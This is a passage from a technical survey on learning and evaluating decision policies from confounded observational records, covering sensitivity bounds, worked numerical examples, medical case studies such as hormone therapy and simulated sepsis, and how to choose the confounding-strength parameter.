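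In one example, four treated patients have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and come from a group in which physicians treated half. With Γ = 2, each patient's weight lies between 1.5 and 3. If all four have weight 1.5, the weighted average reward is 0.5. Raising the weight to 3 for the patients with the lowest one, two, three or four rewards gives averages of 0.44, 0.433, 0.457 and 0.5, respectively. The average falls and then rises, so the search can stop at the first rise, and the worst case is 0.433.

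Four untreated patients have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The least favourable weights raise their average from 0.25 to 0.283. Treating everyone therefore improves on treating no one by at least 0.433 − 0.283 = 0.15, compared with an estimate of 0.25 that ignores confounding. (With eight patients, sampling error would swamp either number.)

To learn a policy that depends on the state, Kallus and Zhou repeat three steps:

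1. Compute every round's score under the current policy and find the worst weights by sorting.
2. Hold these weights fixed and adjust the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the weighted average.
3. Recompute the scores, because the worst weights change with the policy.

This search can stop at a policy that is only locally best. In their simulations, Kallus and Zhou restarted it 15 times from random points and returned the baseline policy if no run found one guaranteed to improve on it. For small decision trees, they give a slower integer program that avoids this problem by searching the whole class.

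### What the no-harm guarantee requires

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability,

true improvement ≥ guaranteed improvement in the sample − C / (ν √n)

where n is the number of recorded rounds and ν is a lower limit on the true propensity of every action. C depends on the range of the rewards, the number of actions, the flexibility of the policy class and the required confidence. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero, so if the class contains the baseline, the best policy has a guaranteed improvement of at least zero. It therefore does no worse than the baseline, apart from the sampling term. If the guaranteed improvement is well above zero, the user knows before deployment that the policy helps.

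The sampling term can be large when the expert rarely takes some action. If ν falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the analyst needs 100 times as many rounds to keep the term the same.

The proof also requires the true weights to lie within the range that Γ sets, and for some experts no finite Γ is large enough. In the clinic example, with "always treatment 0" as the baseline, the method certifies a harmful switch to treatment 1 for every finite Γ.

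### Worst-case value and worst-case improvement

An analyst can also ignore the baseline and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. The two criteria can disagree. Suppose treatment's value lies between 0.45 and 0.65, the baseline's lies between 0.40 and 0.50, and the two vary independently. Treatment has the higher worst-case value, 0.45 compared with 0.40, but its value could still be 0.05 below the baseline's.

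| Criterion | Treat | Keep the baseline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | 0.45 | 0.40 | Treat |
| Lowest possible improvement over the baseline | −0.05 | 0 | Keep the baseline |
| Largest possible shortfall against the better of the two | 0.05 | 0.25 | Treat |

Treatment has the higher worst-case value, but it fails the improvement test because it could be worth 0.45 while the baseline is worth 0.50. If treatment were already the standard, the same test would keep it, because switching away could lose 0.25. Whenever the intervals overlap, the test keeps the current policy.

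The third row shows a different kind of minimax regret, which measures the shortfall against the better action and uses no default. This rule can also lead to hedging, since treating a randomly chosen five sixths of the patients reduces the largest possible shortfall from 0.05 to 0.042.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the best policies for the first two criteria under the marginal sensitivity model with two actions. If any policy is allowed, the rules apply separately in each state. The value rule treats when the lower bound for treatment is above the lower bound for no treatment. The improvement rule, with no treatment as the baseline, treats only when the lower bound for treatment is above the *upper* bound for no treatment. The value rule therefore also treats everyone the improvement rule treats.

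The value rule can treat patients even when the ordinary estimate implies that treatment harms them. Suppose physicians treat half of the patients in some state, and every treated patient has a reward of 0.5. Untreated patients have rewards of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.55. With Γ = 2, treatment is worth exactly 0.5, but withholding treatment could be worth as little as 0.41, so the value rule treats.

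This may explain a result from Jin and colleagues on Head Start, the American preschool programme for disadvantaged children. A method that ignores confounding enrols no children, while their robust method gives priority to those with lower family income and less educated mothers. The worst-case improvement over no enrolment can never exceed the ordinary estimate of that improvement, so the change presumably comes from the value rule.

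### The hormone-therapy study

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on a well-known case in which observational data misled physicians. Hormone therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and early observational studies suggested that it also prevented heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, coronary heart disease was so much more common among women on the therapy that the researchers stopped that arm early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better, and the data did not record these habits.

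Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and used 13,594 women in the trial to estimate how those policies would perform. The baseline was to treat no one.

The outcome was partly artificial. It was systolic blood pressure plus a constant λ for treated women. Lower is better, and λ was negative to represent relief from symptoms. Kallus and Zhou varied it from −0.5 to −1.5. These are their results for λ = −0.93, with Γ converted from the logarithms they report:

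| Γ | Outcome compared with treating no one (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 |
| 1.11 | +0.25 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 |
| 1.28 | +0.02 |
| 1.35 | +0.08 |

When Γ was close to 1, the learned policy did harm, as did two standard methods that assume no confounding. At slightly larger values the policy was beneficial, but the benefit was gone by 1.28. At very large values, the method treated no one. For moderate values of λ, the robust policies tended to treat younger women, which agrees with medical evidence that the therapy is riskier for older women.

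The size of the benefit is much less certain than the pattern. The published table has no standard errors. If blood pressure in the trial had a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is typical at this age, the difference between two arms of 6,800 women each would have a standard error of about 0.3, so a gain of 0.47 could be partly luck. The formula for the test also treats the arms as equal in size, although 50.2% of the women were on the therapy. With raw pressures of around 130, this would make treating everyone look about 1 point worse than it is, unless Kallus and Zhou first subtracted the average pressure. They regard the imbalance as negligible.

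Some results also look worse than the guarantee suggests. At λ = −1.43, policies with Γ up to 1.17 did about 0.2 better than treating no one, but the policy for Γ = 1.28 did 0.51 worse. A larger Γ therefore did not reliably make the policy safer in practice. These results are consistent with the theorem, since the true confounding may have been stronger than Γ = 1.28, and the women in the trial were not a random sample of those in the observational study.

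### Sharper bounds and better estimates

The bound that Kallus and Zhou use is not sharp, so it can fail to show a real improvement. For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are mild cases and half are severe, and physicians treat half of each group. All the treated mild patients recover, as do 40% of the untreated mild ones. The candidate policy treats only mild patients, and the baseline treats no one. The estimated improvement is 0.30 if confounding is ignored.

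With Γ = 2, the original method finds a guaranteed improvement of zero. Among treated patients, the worst case gives mild patients a weight of 1.5 and severe patients a weight of 3, which lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.333. Among untreated patients, it gives the highest weight to mild patients who recovered, and the average score for the untreated group is −0.333. The sharp bound requires the weights to average correctly within each group. Under that requirement, treating a mild patient is worth 1 and not treating one is worth at most 0.55, so the improvement is at least 0.45 for each mild patient, or 0.225 overall.

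A continuous state creates infinitely many such constraints, so Ishikawa and colleagues replace them with a manageable number. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, to build smooth functions of the state, and require the weights to average correctly when multiplied by each one. In the hospital example, two functions would be enough, one that is 1 for mild patients and 0 otherwise, and one that is the reverse. With too few functions, the bound is still valid but wider than necessary.

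Finding the worst-case weights is a convex problem, so a solver can find the true worst case. Convex duality also turns this minimization over weights into a maximization over new variables. The learner can then optimize the policy and these variables together, instead of alternating between updating the policy and updating an opponent. Ishikawa and colleagues prove that with enough data the learned policy approaches the best sharp guarantee in its class, which they present as the first such result. Their method also handles continuous actions, such as drug doses.

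Hess and colleagues remove the inner problem with a formula for the sharp bound, so the learner only has to estimate the bound and maximise it over policies. They criticise the earlier method as unstable because it divides by propensities. For an action with a nominal propensity of 0.02, for example, the weights at Γ = 2 run from 25.5 to 99, so a few rounds can determine the result.

Hess and colleagues' estimator also corrects for errors in the estimated propensities and reward distributions. They prove that it is efficient, meaning that with large samples no other unbiased estimator has a lower variance. The learner can use it to maximise either worst-case value or improvement over a baseline. They report that in experiments on synthetic and real data, the estimator did better than existing methods and than a version that uses the formula without the correction.

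Jin and colleagues use a similar correction for two actions. In the method of Kallus and Zhou, an error in the estimated propensities adds directly to the possible loss. With the correction, small errors largely cancel. Ignoring constants, propensities estimated from a record of 10,000 rounds then need to be accurate to about 0.1 instead of 0.01. Analysts can therefore estimate them with flexible methods such as random forests, which learn complicated patterns but converge slowly.

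None of this narrows the sharp interval itself, which keeps the same width however good the estimator.

### Moving to a new population

All these guarantees apply to the population that produced the record. If another population differs only in its mix of observed states, an analyst can average the sharp bounds again using the new mix. In a second hospital where 20% of patients are mild cases, treating only those patients would improve on treating no one by at least 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. This calculation fails if the hidden variable is distributed differently in the second hospital than in the first among patients with the same observed state.

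Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, allow for more kinds of difference by combining several datasets from other populations. They assume that the datasets contain instruments, proxies or negative controls (variables with no direct causal link to the action or to the outcome), rather than limiting the confounder's strength. They also need to know which parts of the environment differ between populations. Under these conditions, the combined data identify the rewards in the new population even when no single dataset would.

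Liao and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. This is also a worst-case rule, but it guards only against sampling error. For simple linear models, the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of records N grows, whereas a bound based on Γ keeps its width. The method requires suitable instruments or proxies.

*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) combines sharp bounds with worst-case policy learning for violations of a different assumption. That assumption concerns groups of people defined by how they would respond to being assigned a treatment.

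### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Using the least favourable weights means assuming that hidden information pushed every decision in the most damaging direction. Few real confounders do this, and Kallus and Zhou accept that their range of weights may be too pessimistic. In the hormone study with λ = −1.50, where treatment was beneficial for most women, the policy for Γ = 1.05 did 0.37 better than treating no one, but the policy for Γ = 1.28 did 0.09 worse. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when treatment is this favourable, a method that ignores confounding does better than theirs.

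Some of the caution comes from the loose bound, not the worst-case principle. Jin and colleagues show this in a simulation with 2,000 records and a true Γ of about 4.5. According to their published equations, treatment helps about 59% of the simulated people, while a method that assumes no confounding treats 95%. As the assumed Γ rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method and more gradually under the improvement rule with the sharp bound.

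The choice of criterion also had a large effect. The improvement rule did better than the value rule when the assumed Γ was below the true one, and worse when it was above. It performed best at a Γ of about 2.7. These results come from only one simulated environment, but there is a general reason to expect the improvement rule to do poorly when Γ is too high. If the record contains both the lowest and highest possible rewards, the bounds approach the no-assumption bounds as Γ grows. Those bounds can never show that one action is better than another, so the improvement rule ends up at the baseline.

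Kallus and Zhou reply that the baseline is meant to be a policy that users would not want to abandon without strong evidence. That is convincing for a toxic drug, where wrongly withholding treatment is safer than wrongly giving it. It is much less convincing when the baseline is merely what people happened to do before. In that case, the value rule or the shortfall against the better action seems more suitable. Users who think strong confounding is rare can also limit the total deviation of the weights with the budget described earlier.

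In some tasks, it may be better to leave the decision to the expert in some states. Jin and colleagues consider similar policies, which let some people choose for themselves when the bounds are not informative enough, because those people may act on useful private information. In the coin game with Γ = 4, the best guarantee without the expert is 0.5, and leaving the decision to the expert earns 0.8.

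### What demonstrations would need

An analyst can estimate the nominal propensities and, given Γ, the range of the weights from the states and actions recorded in demonstrations. But these methods also need rewards to compute every score, and demonstrations don't include rewards.

A formula for the reward is not always enough to calculate the missing rewards. In a one-step task, if the reward depends only on the observed state and the action, the hidden variable cannot affect it, and an imitator that knows the formula can pick the best action. If the hidden variable does affect the outcome, someone has to supply what happened in each round. Sometimes the recording continues long enough to show this. Drone footage, for example, shows how close a car came to the one ahead after the driver braked, so an engineer with an agreed scoring rule could calculate the rewards. A hospital might link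 its treatment records to a register of deaths.

Scoring a random sample of the rounds is enough, although the sampling error then depends mainly on the sample's size. Scoring only certain rounds, such as those that ended in a crash, creates a second selection problem that Γ does not cover.

When the reward is unknown, an analyst can list candidate rewards and take the worst case over them too, as Ruan and colleagues do. This is useful only if the list is fairly narrow. If it contains both a reward and its negative, any policy that gains under one loses the same amount under the other, so no policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

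Imitation learning usually makes up for missing rewards by assuming that the expert acts well, but the marginal sensitivity model rules out an expert whose hidden information fully determines its action. An analyst who combines the two would have to believe that the expert chooses well enough for its actions to reveal the reward, yet has some chance of taking every action whatever its hidden information.

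## Evaluating policies over many steps under bounded confounding

A bound on confounding that gives a narrow interval for one decision can give a very wide one for ten. This problem affects off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another. The standard approach weights each recorded trajectory by the product of its inverse propensity weights, one per step. If the expert takes each of two actions half the time, a trajectory that follows a given ten-step plan gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With Γ = 2, the true weight at each step lies between 1.5 and 3, so the weight of the whole trajectory can be anywhere from about 58 to 59,049.

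*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where weak confounding at each step adds up to a large error. A hidden fair coin flip sets U to 0 or 1 for the whole episode, and the final reward equals U whatever the actions, so every policy is worth 0.5. The expert picks action 1 with probability 52.3% when U = 1 and 47.7% when U = 0. Among recorded episodes with action 1 at all ten steps, 71% have U = 1, so standard evaluation values "always 1" at 0.71. With fifty steps the estimate is 0.99, and more data would not correct the error.

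How badly the errors accumulate depends on whether the confounder influences a single decision, takes a new value at each step, or stays fixed and influences every decision.

### One confounded decision

In some settings, an experienced person makes one decision using unrecorded impressions, and everyone then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues derive bounds for this case. The analyst has to know which decision was confounded. The hidden variable can be lasting, such as undiagnosed heart failure, as long as it influenced no other decision.

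Their limit is Rosenbaum's, so their Γ runs on a different scale from the marginal model's.

For the unconfounded decisions, the method uses ordinary importance weights. For the confounded one, the record supplies the outcomes of the cases in which the expert took the action, and the analyst needs a worst-case value for the rest. Namkoong and colleagues find it by fitting a prediction of the reward with a lopsided loss:

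- Γ · (prediction − reward)² when the prediction is too high
- (reward − prediction)² when the prediction is too low

Overestimates carry a larger penalty, so the best prediction falls below the average. This prediction serves as the lower bound for the missing cases. In the coin game with q = 0.8, the Rosenbaum ratio is 16 and action 1 earned a reward in 80% of the rounds where the expert took it. The best prediction is then 0.2, so always choosing action 1 is worth at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is its true value.

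An analyst can do this fit with standard regression software, even when states and rewards are continuous. The method needs one fit for each action at the confounded step. If the first of five decisions is confounded and each has eight possible actions, the method takes 8 fits, while bounding every sequence of actions separately would take 32,768.

The saving can loosen the bound, because the method fits the reward multiplied by the importance weights of the later steps, and so treats variation in those weights like variation in the reward. Suppose every trajectory earns a reward of 1, and the later weights are 0 or 2 with equal probability. The missing cases are then also worth 1, but with Γ = 4 the fit gives them a value of only 0.4. The bound is still valid, but it is not sharp when the later decisions need much reweighting.

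Namkoong and colleagues test the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator has 1,440 patient states, eight combinations of treatments and at most five steps. In it, a policy that gives antibiotics on admission is better than one that does not. In the harder test, with a true Γ of 5, the simulated physicians gave antibiotics on admission to 69% of patients whose hidden variable favoured recovery and to 31% of the others, which makes antibiotics look more useful than they are. The bounds still show that the antibiotic policy is better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, just above the true value.

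A cruder bound, which divides every positive total reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ, can rank the two policies only up to Γ = 1.75. In both calculations only the admission decision is confounded, so the difference between 5.6 and 1.75 comes entirely from how the bound is computed.

In a second simulation, clinicians treat minimally verbal children with autism. They start some children on language therapy and decide at week 12 whether to add a speech-generating device, based partly on unrecorded impressions of who would benefit. In one version, this adaptive approach is worse than using the device throughout, but standard evaluation ranks it higher. The robust bound for Γ = 2 shows that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive approach is better, and the method confirms this for Γ up to 4.2.

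Even without confounding, importance weighting becomes unreliable beyond about ten steps because too few recorded trajectories resemble those the new policy would produce. Allowing two to five confounded decisions also makes the worst-case problem nonconvex, and Namkoong and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

### A fresh confounder at each step

The problem is much easier when U takes a new, independent value at every step, as oil-price shocks might for a central bank. Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, shows that any policy based on the observed state then has the same value as in an ordinary MDP over the observed states, with transition probabilities averaged over U. The analyst cannot estimate these probabilities directly from the recorded data, because the expert's choices depended on U, but Γ confines them to a known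 set. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP, and standard methods can find a policy's worst-case value in it.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, build their method on the robust Bellman update. An ordinary Bellman update calculates the value of an action from the values of the states it may lead to. The robust version does this under the worst transition probabilities that the limit allows. For an action x in a state s, it works as follows:

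1. Estimate the nominal propensity P(x | s), written P below. The true frequency of each next state is then the recorded frequency multiplied by a factor between P + (1 − P)/Γ and P + Γ(1 − P).
2. Give each recorded transition a target, which is its reward plus the discount factor times the worst value of the next state. The previous round of the calculation has already supplied that worst value.
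3. Apply the largest factor to the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of the targets and the smallest factor to the others. The resulting average is the worst value of x in s.
4. To evaluate a policy, average these worst values over the actions it might take. To learn a policy, pick the action with the highest worst value.
5. Move back one step and repeat. In an endless task, repeat until the values stop changing.

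If a is the smallest factor, P + (1 − P)/Γ, the third step has a simple formula:

worst value = a · (average target) + (1 − a) · (average of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of targets)

This is Dorn and Guo's formula for a single decision, with the target in place of the reward. The reward here depends only on the state, action and next state, so the confounder can affect it only through the next state.

For example, suppose that each day a stable patient on a ward either stays stable or deteriorates permanently. Physicians give a certain drug half the time, and 10% of the recorded patients on it deteriorate per day. With Γ = 2 the factors are 0.75 and 1.5, so the true daily risk is between 7.5% and 15%. The uncorrected estimate is that 35% of patients would still be stable after ten days on the drug, with bounds of 20% and 46%. Errors still accumulate over the ten days, but the interval remains useful.

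The calculation can treat each state separately because it assumes that, given the current state, U is independent of all earlier states, actions and values of U. The past then adds no information about what happens next, and the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. If U persisted, the patients still stable on the second day would be disproportionately robust, and the analyst would have to work out the worst case for both days together. Bruns-Smith and Zhou still let the distribution of U depend on the current state.

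The actions within one state are still linked, because the expert's true propensities must add up to 1 for every value of U. With two actions, their worst cases can still occur together, but with three they may not. Suppose each of three actions has a nominal propensity of 1/3, and Γ = 2. When rewards vary continuously, the worst case for an action needs its true propensity to be either 1/2 or 1/5 at every value of U. Three propensities that are each 1/2 or 1/5 can't add up to 1, so the worst cases for the three actions can't all occur in the same environment.

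For a policy that mixes several actions in one state, the update can therefore give a bound that is valid but lower than necessary. The same applies to one-step bounds that average over actions, including the formula of Hess and colleagues. Policies that take only one action in each state avoid this problem, because the other propensities can always be adjusted to fit.

### How far the bounds support a new policy

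Bruns-Smith handles the linked actions by solving a single problem in each state that covers all of them. He also adds a second limit, Δ, on the odds ratio between a transition's probability given U and its recorded probability. An analyst may be able to justify a small Δ by knowing, for instance, that nothing unrecorded could greatly change how a drug works. When U has no effect on the transitions, their recorded probabilities are unbiased, however strongly U influenced the expert.

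He tested both limits on four small tasks by checking when a new policy is certain to do better than the recorded one, which is the comparison an imitator needs. With Γ alone and each action treated separately, the guarantee held up to Γ = 6 in one task and failed before Γ = 3 in the others. In a 16-state grid, adding Δ = 2 preserved the guarantee for every Γ tested, up to 10.

Some of this gain may come from Bruns-Smith's further assumption, in these tests, that U is a fair coin. If the expert takes an action 80% of the time, the propensities under the two values of U must average 80%. Since neither can exceed 100%, the lower one is at least 60%, however large Γ is. One task with a large gain had only two actions and kept the gain even when Δ was very large, so neither Δ nor the linked actions can explain it. However, Bruns-Smith reports that changing the weighting of the coin made little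 difference to his results.

Solving a separate problem for every state is impossible when states are continuous or have many variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou instead compute a policy and a bound by adapting fitted-Q iteration, which uses regression to learn the value of every state and action. At each step, one regression predicts the cutoff that marks off the lowest share of targets, and another predicts the worst-case value. A correction makes the worst-case value insensitive to small errors in the cutoff, so halving the cutoff's error reduces its effect on the worst-case value to about a quarter.

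The dataset contains only states and actions, and the analyst supplies the reward as a known formula. The method can therefore work on demonstrations if the recorded states contain everything the formula needs, as with drone footage and an agreed scoring rule. It still does not apply to experts whose hidden information determines their actions.

### Limiting the transitions instead of the expert's choices

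In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) place the limit directly on the transitions. They assume that the true probability of each next state is between 1/Λ and Λ times the recorded one, where Λ (lambda) may differ between states and actions. The robust update has the same form as before, but uses 1/Λ in place of a and the lowest 1/(Λ + 1) of the targets. The bounds are sharp for any number of actions because the limit applies to each action separately and does not involve propensities.

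This model can also include an expert that always acts on what it sees. Suppose a driver brakes only when there are brake lights ahead, and the recorded braking leads to a near miss in 10% of cases. If the driver always braked, the figure would be 15%. No finite Γ admits this driver, but Λ = 1.5 does. However, the record must include every next state that could follow the action. In the coin game with an expert that never errs, failures never appear, so no finite Λ is large enough either.

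An analyst who knows something about the expert's choices can lose precision by switching models. In the ward example, Γ = 2 implied a daily risk of at most 15%, while Λ = 2 allows up to 20%. Each bound is sharp under its own model's assumptions.

Bennett and colleagues also deal with sampling error, which earlier methods for long tasks mostly did not address. Their estimator combines the worst-case values, the cutoffs and an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst environment. Errors in these components affect the result only as products or squares. With large samples, no well-behaved estimator has lower variance, and the analyst can compute a confidence interval for the bound. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the lower bound gives a figure that accounts for both confounding and limited data.

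In the simulation with 20,000 recorded transitions, the combined estimator had the lowest average error at every Λ tested. At Λ = 1, its mean squared error was 0.000005, compared with 0.00024 for the worst-case values alone. At Λ = 2, 4 and 8, the differences were smaller than the variation between the ten repetitions. The simulation therefore supports the theory most clearly at Λ = 1, where there is no confounding to guard against.

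### Long-run averages

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds the long-run average reward per step for tasks that never end. It uses an occupancy ratio w(s), the share of time the new policy spends in state s divided by the share the expert spends there. If the new policy would visit a state twice as often as the expert, each recorded reward in that state counts double.

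The ratio must satisfy a balance condition, because the new policy must enter each state as often as it occupies that state. The condition depends on the true propensities, which the analyst knows only to within the range Γ allows. For any proposed set of ratios, a linear program can check whether some propensities in that range satisfy the condition. The lowest and highest rewards among the ratios that pass are sharp bounds on the new policy's reward.

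Finding those extremes is hard because the unknown ratios and propensities are multiplied together. An exact version of the problem grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so Kallus and Zhou also offer an approximate search. If the search stops at a local optimum, the reported interval can be too narrow, which makes it unsafe to rely on. Methods that solve a simple problem at each step avoid this risk.

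The approach requires w(s) to be the same for every value of U. A fresh confounder satisfies this. Kallus and Zhou state that a fixed trait such as socio-economic status does too, but that claim seems too strong. Suppose robust patients are always healthy under any policy, while frail patients are healthy half the time under the expert and never under the new policy. For the healthy state, w(s) is then 1 for robust patients and 0 for frail ones. A trait that changes how people respond to treatment will usually violate the condition, and Bruns-Smith treats the method as applying to fresh confounders.

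### A confounder that stays fixed

When a lasting trait such as frailty influences every decision, the observed states no longer form an MDP, because a patient's whole history carries information about U. Multiplying the bounds on the weights across all steps still gives a valid interval, but a very wide one. From those bounds alone, the share of patients on the ward still stable after ten days could be anywhere between 2% and 96%.

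An analyst who applies the fresh-confounder update anyway may get a narrow interval that excludes the true value. In the fixed-coin example, suppose the expert picks action 1 two thirds of the time when U = 1 and one third of the time when U = 0. Then U = 1 in 99.9% of recorded episodes with ten actions of 1. If the analyst uses the sequence of past actions as the state and sets Γ = 4, which is large enough to allow for this expert, the update gives a lower bound of 0.998 on the value of "always 1", although the true value is 0.5.

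Bruns-Smith tested how much the bounds tighten if the confounder is assumed to be drawn independently at each step. He compared his bounds, which rely on this assumption, with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which do not, in tasks where only the first decision was confounded. In a five-step task, the estimated value was 0.52 when confounding was ignored, and the lower bound was 0.25 with the assumption and 0.04 without it. In a 20-step task, the estimate was −15.7, and the lower bounds were −16.0 and −64.5, respectively.

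The last figure probably overstates the effect of persistence. In the usual version of that task, each step subtracts one point, so no policy could score below −20. A bound of −64.5 must then partly reflect looseness in the method, and the treatment of later importance weights described above is a likely cause. The two methods also define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith used the same value of Γ for both, the older bounds improved in two of the four tasks but remained unusable in the other two.

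Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study a different problem with a fixed confounder, which they call a global confounder, as Kausik and others (2024) did in work on offline evaluation. Given one recorded trajectory, they look for the policy that would have had the best worst-case outcome for that same patient. The trajectory changes the probabilities of the possible values of U. It also shows that the recorded outcome would have happened again if the physician had taken the same action in the same state at that moment.

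One approach limits how far the transitions for each value of the unobserved confounder U may differ from the average over all patients. Solving the full problem requires using one consistent set of transitions at all times, which is intractable except in toy examples. The approach therefore lets the worst case vary freely between times, states and actions. For example, it can treat the same patient as diabetic on Monday and not on Tuesday if that gives a worse outcome. The result is still a valid lower bound on the policy's value, because the extra possibilities can only lower it.

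In their tests, again on simulated sepsis patients, the hidden variable was diabetes, which affected 20% of the population. They started from trajectories in which half the actions were random. The table gives the average improvement over the patient's actual outcome, on a scale where death scores −10 and discharge scores 10.

| Patients | Improvement estimated in the worst case | Improvement in the full simulator |
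|---|---|---|
| Diabetic | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 7.4 ± 10.7 |
| Not diabetic | −0.5 ± 9.1 | 5.0 ± 7.4 |

The policies did better than their worst-case estimates, as they should, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had only ten trajectories and these varied widely. The method also starts from transition probabilities averaged over the whole population, which the researchers could take from the simulator but which a confounded record does not provide. For example, if physicians give a drug mainly to diabetic patients, its recorded effects are mostly its effects on diabetics.

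### Matching the method to the record

The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the confounder.

| Method | Assumption about the confounder | Output | Sharpness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | Influences one known decision; may persist | Bounds on a given policy | Not sharp in general | One regression per action; needs short tasks |
| Bruns-Smith | Fresh at each step; limits on choices and transitions | Lower bound on a given policy | Each update is sharp given the assumed distribution of U; the total can be loose in short tasks | One optimisation per state and step |
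| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Fresh at each step; limit on choices | Bounds and a learned policy | Sharp for two actions; otherwise can be loose for mixed policies | Two regressions per step |
| Bennett and colleagues | Fresh at each step; limit on transitions | Bounds with confidence intervals | Sharp for any number of actions | Three functions to estimate |
| Kallus and Zhou | Same occupancy ratio for every value of U; limit on choices | Bounds on long-run average reward | Sharp if solved exactly | Nonconvex search; finite state space |
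| Lally and colleagues | Fixed for the episode; limit on transitions | A policy for one recorded trajectory, with a lower bound | Not sharp | One nonconvex problem per time, state and action |

Most of these methods assume that U is drawn anew at each step, and an analyst can partly check that assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that it implies the recorded next state depends only on the current state and action. The expert's actions should not depend on the earlier history either. In the fixed-coin example with probabilities of two thirds and one third, the expert repeats its previous action 56% of the time instead of 50%, so an analyst with a long enough record could detect that U persists.

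If the check fails, the cause may be a fixed trait or a missing state variable. Methods for partially observable problems may then suit the record better, if it contains suitable proxies. A record can also pass the check when the draws aren't fresh. The ward records in the earlier hospital example would pass because every patient there received the same drug and recovered, even though frailty persists.

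## Choosing the confounding-strength parameter

For a single decision, logged data can't determine Γ, because a model with no hidden variable fits any record perfectly. Setting this limit therefore requires knowledge from outside the record, and the available methods differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

### The value at which the recommendation flips

Before choosing Γ, an analyst can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. The analyst computes the bounds at Γ = 1, then raises Γ in small steps until the interval for the improvement includes zero. The value of Γ at that point is the breakdown value, which *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) calls the critical value.

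In the earlier example with average rewards of 0.8 after action 1 and 0.3 after action 0, the breakdown value is 3.5. The expert took each action half the time, so action 1 stays the better choice unless an unrecorded factor could move that probability above 78% or below 22%. The guaranteed advantage over the expert also disappears at Γ = 3.5, where always choosing action 1 is worth at least 0.55, the same as the expert earned. The analyst has to judge only whether the true Γ is above or below 3.5, which is easier than estimating it.

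Hess and colleagues describe this search as a common strategy for selecting Γ. But a policy learner can't use the breakdown value as its Γ, because the guaranteed improvement there is zero by construction. The result also depends on the criterion, since a learner that maximises worst-case value would choose action 1 at every Γ in this example. A high breakdown value doesn't guarantee that the choice is right either, since no finite Γ overturns the choice of the worse treatment in the clinic example.

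Γ limits only the hidden variable's link to the action, not its link to the reward. For linear regression, *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) proposes a breakdown value that covers both links, called the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain in both the action and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

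For example, in a survey from Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of pro-peace attitudes. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in who was injured to reduce this estimate to zero. But a confounder related to injury and attitudes as strongly as gender is, one of the best predictors of injury, would lower the estimate only to 0.08.

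### Benchmarking against recorded variables

Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, used the word "benchmarking" for taking reference points from the data when speculating about omitted confounders. For Γ, the analyst pretends that a recorded variable is missing. Vízner (2026), in *When the Propensity Model Is Wrong*, a bachelor's thesis, sets out the usual steps:

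1. Estimate the propensity in every round from all the recorded variables.
2. Leave out one variable and estimate the propensities again.
3. In each round, compare the odds from the two estimates, and keep the largest ratio in either direction.
4. Repeat this for every variable and take the largest result as the benchmark.

Suppose drone footage shows whether the road is wet, and half the recorded cases are wet. At a certain speed and distance, drivers brake 70% of the time on wet roads and 30% on dry ones. Without the road variable, the estimated probability of braking is 50% on both. Including it raises the estimate on wet roads to 70%, which raises the odds of braking from 1 to 2.33. If no other variable has a larger effect, the benchmark for the confounding-strength parameter is about 2.3.

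*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) uses a benchmark and a breakdown value to calculate how many times stronger than a recorded variable a confounder must be to change the result. With a benchmark of 2.33 and a breakdown value of 3.5, the confounder would have to shift the log-odds about 1.5 times as far as the wet road does.

A few unusual rounds can determine the benchmark. If only 10% of the roads were wet, and drivers braked 70% of the time there and 48% elsewhere, the benchmark would still be about 2.3, even though the ratio on the other 90% would be only 1.09. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) instead limits the average squared ratio of the propensities, which makes comparison with recorded variables easier.

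### Why the hidden variable may be stronger

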